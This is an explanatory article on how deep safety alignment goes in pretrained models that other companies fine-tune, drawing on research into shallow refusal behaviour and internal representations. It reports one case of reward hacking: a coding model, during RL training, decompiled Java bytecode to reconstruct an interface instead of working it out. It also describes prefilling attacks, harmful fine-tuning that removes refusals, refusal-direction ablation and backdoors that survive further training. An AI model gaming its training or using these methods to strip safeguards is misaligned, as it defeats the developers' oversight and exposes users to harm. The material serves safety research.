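# How deep post-hoc alignment goes when applied to a third-party pretrained model

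## What does a developer inherit with someone else's pretrained model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of development, the network learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model into an assistant or an agent. It includes most of the deliberate alignment work, which trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, be honest, and keep to a particular character.

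The developer who aligns a model need not be the one who pretrained it. Some companies publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, and anyone with enough hardware can download such an open-weight model and train it further. A developer who does this is aligning the model post hoc, after it has already acquired knowledge, habits and associations from data the developer never saw. Does the added training change what the model represents and tends to do, or mainly what it says? The question matters practically as well as scientifically, because companies already sell coding tools built on inherited models.

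### From text to the next token

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position in the text draw information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately. In the standard design, both steps add their output to the existing vector, so information accumulates from layer to layer. The vector at the word "bank" mostly reflects the word itself in early layers, but in later layers it can reflect whether the sentence is about a river or a robbery. After the final layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

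*Kimi K3*, the model card (the short public description that accompanies a release) for Moonshot AI's Chinese open-weight model, lists 93 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers and a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens. A prompt of a thousand tokens therefore produces a grid of internal states a thousand positions wide and 93 layers high. A representation is a pattern in that grid that encodes some property of the input.

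Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. For pretraining, the loss on a text x₁ … x_T is

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

which is large wherever the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, put the scale at 15 trillion text tokens for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2, and roughly 15 trillion more of mixed text and images to turn it into K2.5. What comes out of pretraining is a base model, and a base model continues documents. Given a question it may answer, or it may write four more questions, as an exam paper would.

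### The tools of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but trains the model on example conversations or completed tasks. Usually only the tokens in the assistant's responses count towards the loss.

Preference training trains a model on comparisons between responses. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two responses, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the model is then trained to produce responses that this network scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second network and trains the model to favour the preferred response over the rejected one more than it did at the start.

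In general, reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a score. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had its model make a group of attempts at a coding problem, scored them, and updated the weights so that the better attempts became more likely. Cursor added smaller rewards for coding style and communication. It also regularised the training with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, which developers commonly use to keep a model's outputs from drifting too far from a reference. RL can reinforce any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the developer didn't intend. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that, while training the successor model, Cursor's engineers caught it decompiling Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface that it was supposed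 to work out on its own.

All these methods score the text a model produces, and in their ordinary form none includes a term for the model's internal computation. Training changes whichever weights most readily improve the score. Changing how the model begins its responses might improve the score as well as changing how it represents harm would, so good behaviour after post-training doesn't show how deep the change goes.

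Developers can update every weight or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it, giving W′ = W + BA. The rank is the shorter dimension of the thin matrices. For a 7,168 by 7,168 matrix, which holds about 51 million numbers, a rank-64 adapter trains 917,504 numbers, under 2 percent as many. A developer who has kept the adapter separate can remove it to recover the original model.

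Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may imitate the teacher's text, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on machine-written examples, or it may match the teacher's probabilities token by token. Teacher and student can be the same network. For example, when Composer 2.5 called a tool that did not exist during training, Cursor inserted a hint listing the real tools, recorded how the hint shifted the model's probabilities, and trained the model without the hint towards those shifted probabilities.

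### Three places to start

What a developer inherits depends on where it begins.

| Starting point | What the developer holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A raw base model | The base weights, the tokenizer, a model card; full control of post-training | The pretraining data and the intermediate checkpoints |
| A finished assistant, trained further | The final weights, the tokenizer, a model card | The same, and also the earlier post-training: its examples, comparisons and rewards, and often the base model from before it |
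| Distillation into a different base | Every teacher response in the training set, which it can read and filter | The data and training that made the teacher respond that way |

The first two rows are hard to tell apart in company announcements, which often use "base" to mean only "the model we started from". Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 the base model for Composer 2, but *Kimi K2.5* announces the release of the post-trained checkpoint, and Cursor describes Composer 2 and 2.5 as built on the same open-source checkpoint. So Cursor very probably started from a finished assistant, though neither company says so explicitly. Even a true base model may be less raw than the name suggests, because the last stage of K2.5's pretraining already included reasoning data with long written chains of thought.

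To choose a base model for Composer 2, Cursor compared GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 on factual knowledge about code, keeping track of a file through many edits, and how well they predicted Cursor's private codebase. It did not use a safety test to choose. Cursor picked K2.5, which came first only on knowledge, and also cites how efficiently the model ran on its infrastructure. It then continued pretraining on a mix dominated by code, followed by a short SFT phase on coding tasks and large-scale RL that updated all the parameters. On CursorBench, the company's benchmark of tasks from its own engineers' sessions, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3. The individual RL steps were still small. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, each step's changes to the 1.04-trillion-parameter model compress to a few gigabytes.

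Users did not necessarily know which model Composer 2 was built on. In March 2026, Moonshot confirmed reports that K2.5 was its foundation, in a statement preserved by the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026).

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, took a lighter approach. Its *Tenet Research Preview* describes RL on Kimi K3 through a rank-64 LoRA, using about 1,750 task environments. Each environment contains a partner's short request, a file of client documents and a grading rubric, with an average of 50 criteria per rubric. Another Kimi model did the grading. On Harvey's own benchmark, Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out tasks as K3, but K3's completion rate was low, so the gain was 9 percentage points. Harvey, too, probably started from a finished assistant. Moonshot trained K3 for its compressed number format "from the SFT stage onward", which implies that the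 released weights had already been through SFT.

Both cases are part of a wider practice. *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」*, a 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, gives two more examples: a coding model from the British company Cosine, trained from Kimi K2.6, and SWE-1.7, the model behind the coding agent Devin, trained from K2.7.

Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, belongs in the third row of the table. Thinking Machines Lab pretrained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, so it is not strictly an inherited model. But according to Raschka, its post-training began with SFT on synthetic data from open-weight teacher models, including Kimi K2.5, and most of the post-training compute then went into RL. Inkling could therefore have picked up some of K2.5's manner from the synthetic data without using any of its weights.

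A developer building on Inkling would have trouble learning this from the official documents. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) covers data provenance in a short paragraph and names no teacher model. The company's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its entry on synthetic data refers to "third party models". In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in the data documentation.

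A pretrained model can come with a full record of its training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models unrelated to Kimi despite the name, was released with 380 checkpoints from every stage of training, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the code and the logs. A developer who notices an odd habit can use these to find the stage at which it appeared and search the data for a cause. With only the final weights, a developer can establish that the habit exists and study the internal states that accompany it, but cannot easily tell whether it came from pretraining or was added on purpose by an earlier post-training team.

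### Five inheritances

*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) groups what a model inherits from its pretrained base under five headings. "What it knows" comes from pretraining. Fine-tuning mostly teaches format, and using it to add new facts makes a model hallucinate more. "How it reads" is the tokenizer, which a developer cannot replace without retraining the input layer. In Câmara's comparison across 31 languages, even the newest commercial tokenizer splits the same legal text into 6.8 times as many tokens in Amharic as in English, and users pay by the token. "How it thinks" covers associations, cultural defaults and the spread of opinions, which reflect the pretraining mix. "What cannot be seen" covers memorised training text, poisoned data and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input pattern triggers. "Whose it is" refers to the licence. For instance, Kimi K3's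 licence permits derivative models but requires a separate agreement with Moonshot from companies that offer the model as a service and earn more than $20 million in any twelve months, according to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*.

The scheme is useful, but the evidence behind it is uneven. Câmara measured the tokenizer effect directly but took the other four headings from earlier work, and declares a conflict of interest as the founder of a company that develops its own language models. The broad claim that fine-tuning leaves a model's decisive properties as the base set them fits Harvey's adapter better than Cursor's model, because Cursor did further pretraining of its own. The model's loss on the company's codebase fell steadily throughout that pretraining, which means that it was learning something about code that K2.5 had not learned. Distillation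 into a different base changes what is inherited again, since the student keeps its own tokenizer and most of its own knowledge, and can pick up the teacher's ways of thinking only through text.

### Four meanings of "deep"

Researchers may mean any of four things when they call alignment deep or shallow, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Response depth is how far into the answer the change reaches. One measures it by comparing the model's token probabilities before and after training at each position in the answer. A refusal that depends on its first few words is shallow in this sense, because different opening words may bring back the old behaviour. A change can affect a whole answer and still be slight in other ways. As a demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab had Inkling fine-tune itself to avoid the letter "e", which took 96 training steps and about 27 minutes. That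 constraint affects every word, but there is little reason to think it changed what the network represents about the world.

Representational depth concerns the other axis of the grid, the layers. It is the extent to which training has changed how the network encodes a situation, rather than only how the final layers turn that encoding into words. Composer 2's continued pretraining probably did change how K2.5 represents code, given what the model learned, but there was no comparable reason for it to change how K2.5 represents a political question or a plea for medical advice. Training can therefore be deep in the network while affecting only a narrow range of situations.

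Durability is how well a change survives further training, whether well-intentioned or malicious. Backdoors show that durability does not depend on breadth. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a small coding model, then trained the model with 3,000 updates of harmless SFT and 150 steps of RL. The backdoor behaviour still appeared in 20 of 100 test cases with the trigger and in none of 100 without it.

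Coverage is the range of situations in which the trained behaviour holds, including ones unlike anything in the training data. Tenet has some coverage, since it beat Kimi K3 on Redline Bench, an unseen test of contract negotiation that Harvey ran in the benchmark's standard setup. Its gain on APEX Agents, another unseen benchmark, is harder to interpret because Harvey's surrounding software alone raises plain K3's score there from 58.8 to 67.5 percent. But all of Tenet's training sits in a LoRA adapter, so anyone who has that adapter separately can undo the training by subtracting the adapter from the model's weights.

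Safety behaviour can be uneven too. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Kimi K2.5 scored 99.5 percent on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests, but 54.1 percent on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, which tests refusals of requests related to weapons and violence. The figures come from a competitor, but they are relevant because Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 and used neither test to choose it.

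## Does safety training change more than the opening words of an answer?

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, which is enough to produce a refusal, and leaves later predictions close to the base model's. They called this shallow safety alignment. The idea is narrower than the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training in general adds mostly style. It is also easier to test, because anyone with both sets of weights can measure how far into an answer the changes extend.

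### Comparing two models one token at a time

Take a prompt and a response to it. At position k, give both models the prompt and the first k − 1 tokens of the response, and record the probability that each assigns to every token v in the vocabulary. The per-token KL divergence is

D(k) = Σᵥ p_aligned(v) · ln [ p_aligned(v) / p_base(v) ].

It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

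Suppose for simplicity that each position has only two options, a refusal word and everything else. At the first position, the aligned model gives the refusal word a probability of 0.98 and the base model gives it 0.10. The divergence is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.90), or about 2.16 nats. Twenty tokens later, the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, and the divergence is about 0.005 nats. By this measure, training has changed the first prediction more than 400 times as much as the later one.

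The divergence between two models can be measured on a response that neither of them wrote, and its meaning depends on the response chosen. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers, which they generated by giving the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of misuse, to a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards. The divergence at position 50 therefore measures how differently the two models would continue a harmful answer after its first 49 tokens. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the base model and its official chat version differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

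### How much a refusal prefix can do

On the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat version began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues made the base models, which had no safety training, start their answers with similar words. Without a required opening, base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, as judged by GPT-4. When its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. The same opening reduced base Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4 to 1.0 percent, lower than the 2.1 percent for its chat version without a required opening. This was the most effective of the five openings tested, but even the least effective reduced the two models' rates to 16.4 and 14.1 percent.

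Pretraining explains most of this. In ordinary text, someone who begins by declining rarely goes on to comply, and the base models had learned that pattern. Safety training can therefore get most of its measured benefit by raising the probability of a refusal opening. The experiment shows only that this shortcut exists. The divergence plot, and how the chat models behaved when their answers did not open with a refusal, are the evidence that Meta's and Google's training works this way.

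When an answer already contained the first five tokens of a harmful reply, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1 percent of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0 percent. These rates are very high for a model that otherwise refuses almost all harmful requests. But even after 40 harmful tokens, 43 percent of answers did not turn out harmful, so the protection probably doesn't depend entirely on the opening words.

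Further training can also quickly remove the opening refusal. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two gradient steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The loss and its gradient were largest at the opening tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there.

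If fine-tuning undoes safety training by changing the opening tokens of an answer, then protecting those tokens should protect the model. The researchers tested this with a modified loss that shrinks the gradient at a position as the new model's probability for the training token rises above the original model's. They made the constraint strong for the first five tokens and weak afterwards. After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 88.9 percent of the time with the ordinary loss and 4.6 percent with the constrained one. The constraint also helped when the training data was harmless. After fine-tuning on a dialogue-summarising task, the harmful rate was 23.4 percent without the constraint and 3.2 percent with it, and the summaries scored nearly as well. The constraint reduced accuracy more on grade-school mathematics, from 41.7 percent to 37.4. This method is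 useful to a company that controls the fine-tuning, but someone who downloads the weights can simply use the ordinary loss.

### Why the training signal runs out

Qi and colleagues blame the training data and the reward, neither of which covers later positions in an answer. People who write example refusals naturally refuse from the start, not halfway through a harmful answer. In RLHF, the model is rewarded for answers it generates itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what would follow one. In the extreme case, training could reduce the probability of the first harmful token to zero and leave the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The whole harmful answer would then have a probability of 0 × 1 = 0, and the model would pass every test in which it starts its own answer.

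This explains why nothing teaches the model to recover from a bad start, but not why training on a complete refusal, many sentences long, changes the later predictions so little. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason. For a correct token of probability p, the SFT loss is −ln p, and training pushes up the token's logit (its raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities) with a strength of 1 − p. A refusal word that the base model gave a probability of 0.10 therefore gets a push of 0.90, while a later word that it already gave 0.98, because the refusal was under way, gets a push of 0.02.

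Their theorem makes this precise for both SFT and DPO. It assumes that for any small ε there is a position after which the base model gives every correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of the model's predictions beyond that position is then smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the logits respond to the weights, so nearly all of the training signal comes from earlier positions. Since the first update hardly changes the later predictions, the same argument applies to every update after it. The theorem also requires a learning rate that gets smaller as the number of steps grows, which limits how much the weights can change in total.

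The assumption of near-certainty suits computer code better than prose. Lyu and colleagues tested it with Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the bound no longer restricts anything, and the gradient on the correct logit is still half its maximum. The researchers call their measurements a "soft" version of the assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many different words would fit. That seems fair, but at 0.5 the theorem only gives a reason to expect early tokens to change more than late ones, and doesn't guarantee that the late ones stay the same.

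Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, offer a rival explanation based on a token's position. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because computing them involves fewer dependent steps and because they influence everything that follows. The two explanations have different implications for a surprising word late in a response. The model should learn little from it if position is what counts, but a lot if predictability is.

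### Teaching a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues tried a remedy that also tests this. They wrote 256 training examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. Half the time the refusal came at once, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text. To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, they mixed in harmless requests with the original model's answers. Meta had not published its alignment pipeline, so they could not add the examples to the original safety training and fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat instead. A developer who inherits a model is usually in the same position.

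The training increased divergence from the base model at later positions of harmful answers. After five harmful tokens, the new model continued harmfully in 2.8 percent of cases, down from 42.1 percent. After 40 tokens, it did so in 4.5 percent, down from 57.0 percent. It also resisted attacks better, including ones it had not trained against. Prompts optimised by automated search succeeded 18.4 percent of the time instead of 36.5 percent, and unusual sampling settings 11.3 percent instead of 54.9 percent. The model's win rate against a reference assistant on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent, and fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety training. A few hundred examples were enough to change predictions far into an answer. This fits the predictability account better than the positional one, because a refusal in the middle of harmful instructions is very unlikely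 text.

The model may have learned something rather specific, though. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same kind of example, then inserted 50 tokens of harmful text into its answers. The model continued harmfully in 9.0 percent of cases when the text came at the start of the answer, and in 22.3 percent when it came partway through a refusal. A version trained only on ordinary refusals did so in 80.4 percent of cases in both situations. A third version, trained to recover from interruptions at many points in a refusal, did so in 11.0 percent of cases at the start and 3.4 percent partway through. The remedy therefore carried over only partly to the unfamiliar situation, and each of the two models trained to recover did best on the failure it had practised.

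### How general is the finding?

The original measurements come from two small models of 2023 and 2024. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, Bach and colleagues found that the divergence between the base and aligned models also falls, from about 1.8 nats at the start of a response to a harmful request to about 0.5 later. That later value is still a hundred times the one in the toy example. Some of the later divergence may have little to do with safety. When they listed the tokens that the base model still favoured more than the aligned model did, most were formatting, punctuation and common words.

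These leftover preferences still matter for safety. Bach and colleagues ran both models side by side and, at each step, lowered the scores of the tokens that the base model preferred. The rate of harmful continuations after a four-token harmful opening fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, and most scores on ordinary benchmarks moved by less than two points. The method requires the base model, so a developer that inherited only a finished assistant cannot use it. It also cannot measure how deep the original safety training went, only the divergence that its own training adds.

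KL divergence can also miss changes that matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead measures how much training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Even its baseline training had an effect well beyond the opening, lowering these log-probabilities by 3.3 on average over positions 20 to 100. A method that trains in stages lowered them by 9.0. In natural logarithms, these drops make a typical unsafe token about 27 times and 8,000 times less likely, respectively.

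A KL plot can hide this kind of suppression because KL divergence weights each token by how often the aligned model would choose it. If training cuts a harmful token's probability from 0.10 to 0.001 and spreads the difference proportionally over the other tokens, the KL divergence is only about 0.10 nats, although the token's log-probability has fallen by 4.6. Safety training may therefore change the later part of a response more than a KL plot shows.

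*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is one of two methods from late 2026 that explicitly address the depth of alignment in their design. It trains reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The reinforcement learning separately scores whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether anything harmful appears, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers something useful. The trained model's divergence from the starting model stays high throughout the response on safety prompts and stays low on general prompts.

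That result is the clearest reported exception to the shallow pattern, but the training started from a reasoning model that had not yet been safety-trained, not from a raw base model. A short warm-up also taught the model to assess, identify, justify, refuse and redirect in that order, and a new format alone would raise the divergence at many positions.

The behavioural results are more persuasive than the plot. One benchmark grades the reasoning and the answer separately. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary RL on a single safety score gave safe answers 98.8 percent of the time, but its reasoning passed only 27.3 percent of the time. When the same starting model was trained with the method of Sun and colleagues, it gave safe answers about as often (98.9 percent), and its reasoning passed 77.9 percent of the time. The method also increased refusals of harmless requests, from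 4.7 to 22.3 percent even in a version trained to limit them.

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead makes use of shallowness. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. In one version, RL rewards it simply for the correct decision in the last turn of a conversation. Across five benchmarks of harmful conversations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded safely 59.9 percent of the time, rising to 66.3 percent with the new instructions alone and 90.4 percent after training.

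The divergence that this training causes extends beyond the first few tokens. It spreads over the positions where the assessment would normally be, peaks near where the decision would be, and fades during the reply. A gap from the plain model, which never received the instructions, lasts through the whole response. But the untrained model also shows that gap when it has the instructions, so the gap comes from the prompt rather than the training. Ma and colleagues scored every model on the plain model's answers, which contain no assessment or decision, so their plot matches token positions rather than actual stages of the text.

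Their interventions are easier to interpret. When they forced the decision to be "refuse", even the untrained model replied safely in all 104 test conversations, much as Qi's base models did after a refusal prefix. When they forced "comply", the untrained model's safety collapsed, while the trained one stayed far safer. This suggests that training taught the model more than which decision to write, since otherwise the two should have failed alike. The extent of this protection varied by model. After a forced refusal followed by some harmful text, the trained Llama stayed much safer than the untrained one, but the trained Qwen3-8B was only slightly safer than its untrained version.

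### When the answer comes after thousands of tokens of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it might decide during that reasoning whether to refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined four open models with up to about 20 billion parameters. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, using the network's internal state at the first token of the reasoning.

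The probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random refusal above a random compliance, was between 0.84 and 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that saw only the text of that first token did little better than guessing. The signal was weak through most of the user's prompt and rose sharply at the end, before the model had written anything.

The reasoning that followed seldom changed the result. Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off at various points and generated eight answers from each. After the first 20 percent of the reasoning, the eight answers were rarely a mix of refusals and compliant answers. Some of the reasoning appeared to swing between refusing and complying, but about three quarters of these swings came when the outcome was already almost fixed. Switching the reasoning on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of prompts. No model became both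 less willing to help with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones.

This extends and complicates Qi's account of shallow alignment. As that account would predict, the outcome depends on something very early, but it is an internal state rather than a stock phrase. That state may predict the outcome well without causing it, and many of the prompts may have been easy to classify. Ri and colleagues could not tell at which stage of training the signal arose, so it may owe more to pretraining than to safety training.

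Other reasoning models fail at the end of their reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in many poorly aligned models, a refusal probe's score stays high throughout the reasoning and then drops sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers traced part of the drop to a small number of attention heads, the units that make up each attention step. Retraining on just the 1.7 percent of the usual safety data with the steepest drops improved safety about as much as retraining on the full set. This finding and Ri's can both be true, because Ri's probes learned to predict the eventual outcome, and a model that habitually loses its refusal at the last moment would be predictable from the start.

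### What output probabilities cannot settle

Divergence between two models' outputs is weak evidence of how much their representations differ. A fixed bonus added to one word's logit would show throughout the response, much like Inkling's avoidance of the letter "e", but for any given text it would leave every internal state before the final scores unchanged. Training could also make the middle layers separate harmful from harmless requests much more sharply, but if the last layer made no use of the difference, the outputs would not diverge at any position.

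Something close to the second case occurs in real models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal states deep into harmful answers. The states for harmful and harmless text were hard to tell apart at the last token the model had written. When the researchers then inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the states at that marker separated clearly and the model began to refuse again. The model evidently still had the information it needed to refuse while it was writing harmful text, although its next-token probabilities gave little sign of it.

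It is too early to conclude that safety training changes a model's outputs and leaves its internal representations alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats that idea as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, not a settled explanation. Testing it requires comparing the same network's internal states before and after safety training, on the same text.

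## What changes inside the network?

Researchers test whether post-training alters a model's representations by running the same text through the network before and after training and comparing the internal states at matching layers and positions. Some methods only read those states, while others copy states or whole layers from one version of the model into the other and observe the effect on the answer.

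### Reading states and moving them

The basic tool for reading a network's internal activations is the probe, usually a linear classifier tested on inputs that were not in its training data. Ri and colleagues used a probe to predict refusals.

A direction is simpler still. For refusal, it is the average state over harmful requests minus the average over harmless ones:

r = mean h(harmful) − mean h(harmless).

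If the model's refusals depend on this direction, adding r to its states should make it refuse harmless requests, and removing each state's component along r should stop it from refusing harmful ones. The removal replaces each state h with h − (h · r̂) r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. For example, if r̂ = (1, 0), the state (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

A successful probe shows that information is present in a state, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching. They record a state in one run, substitute it for the corresponding state in a second run, and check whether the output changes. The two runs can use different texts in one model, or the same text in two versions of a model. Model stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. Both methods work across a base model and its post-trained version because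 the post-trained version started from the base model's weights, so a given vector means roughly the same thing in each.

With a crosscoder, researchers need not choose a property in advance. It is a dictionary of features learned from two models at once. For each input it finds a small set of active features, with strengths fⱼ, and rebuilds both models' states from them:

h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base),  h_chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat).

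Each feature has the same strength in both models but a separate direction dⱼ in each. If a feature's direction in the base model has shrunk to zero length, only the chat model appears to represent that feature.

### Facts and truth carry over

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained models on knowledge, truthfulness and refusal. It describes an earlier study that hinted at its findings, in which Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined how DPO makes a model less toxic. They found that the vectors that promote toxic language remained after training, but the model had learned many small offsets, spread across the network, that bypassed them.

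Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France" to locate factual knowledge. They ran the false statement, replaced one internal state at a time with its counterpart from the true one, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". They averaged the results over many pairs to map which layers and token positions affected the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the positions that mattered were mainly the subject, the object and the last token. The base and Instruct models' maps correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements.

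Those correlations slightly overstate the match, because the researchers set the weaker half of each map's range to zero and rounded the rest to ten levels. Even then, individual spots could differ between the models by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same few places matter in both models, but not always equally.

Internal states moved from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always worked there, but states moved the other way often failed. Post-training had kept the base model's representations of facts usable and added some that the base model could not use.

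The truthfulness direction, which separates true from false statements, carried over almost unchanged from the base model to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on the base model classified statements in the Instruct model about as accurately as the Instruct model's own probe. On statements about cities, the base model's probe scored 95.9 percent and the Instruct model's own scored 94.7, and on all six test sets the gap was under four points in either direction. Steering the Instruct model with the base model's direction also had nearly the same effect as steering it with its own. The two effects were within 0.04 of each other, on a scale where 1 is a full switch between "TRUE" and "FALSE".

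### Refusal does not carry over in the same way

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal has a direction too. The same year, Kissane and colleagues reported in *Base LLMs Refuse Too* that base models already refuse some harmful requests, and that the refusal direction from a post-trained model also works in its base model. Du and colleagues tested the opposite transfer, from a base model to its post-trained version. They computed directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and evaluated them on 100 of each, counting an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

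| Post-trained model | Harmful requests refused: unmodified | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests refused: unmodified | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |

In two of the three models, Llama and Gemma, the base model's refusal direction has little effect on the post-trained model's refusals. In Qwen, removing the base direction cut refusals from 85 to 13 percent, which is most of the reduction achieved by removing the post-trained model's own direction. Du and colleagues nonetheless interpret the Qwen result the same way as the other two.

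Pretraining and post-training seem to contribute different parts of the refusal mechanism. A base model refuses when researchers insert the post-trained model's refusal direction, so its later layers can already turn that signal into a refusal. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that base models usually complete a refusal when given its first words. But the base model does not reliably link harmful requests to the signal, and base Llama-3.1-8B refused only 21 percent of the harmful requests. Post-training appears to build that link along a direction that the base model was not using for this purpose.

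Some of the poor transfer may come from how the base direction was estimated rather than from the network itself. In the base model, adding this direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 59 percent, but removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21 to 17 percent. Because the base model seldom refuses, the difference between its average states on the two sets of requests may partly reflect their differences in topic and wording. The researchers also took Llama's base direction at the fourth token from the end of the prompt and its Instruct direction at the last token. But in Gemma both directions came from the same layer and position, and transfer was still poor.

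The refusal direction seems to settle early in post-training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) took refusal directions from the SFT checkpoints of four model families and applied them to models that had gone through further training. It reports that the directions kept working under every later method except one, which the paper calls amplification forward steering. Du and colleagues found weaker transfer from an SFT model to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which still refused 36 percent of harmful requests after they removed the SFT model's direction. However, their SFT model came from Tülu 3, a separate project that started from the same base, rather than from an earlier stage of Instruct.

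A truth probe built on the base model is therefore likely to keep working after a developer adds its own post-training, but the developer needs to measure the refusal direction again.

### Information that the answers do not use

Training can preserve a direction but change how much, or in what way, the model's answers depend on it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examined this by asking models questions whose answers a probe could also find. The study covers six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families, and their post-trained versions.

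The first question was whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, most of them very unlikely to have been in any training data. Laubrock measured how much more probable the word for "AI" was than the word for "human" as the model's reply, and checked whether this preference was stronger for the AI texts. The study used these probabilities rather than the one-word reply itself because many models gave the same reply to nearly every text.

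The measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell two things apart from a bias towards one answer. Here

d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

where AUC is the same measure as the AUROC of Ri's probes, here for ranking AI texts above human ones, and z converts it into units of a normal distribution. Guessing gives 0. A d′ of 1 means an AUC of about 0.76, and a negative d′ means that the model ranks the texts the wrong way round.

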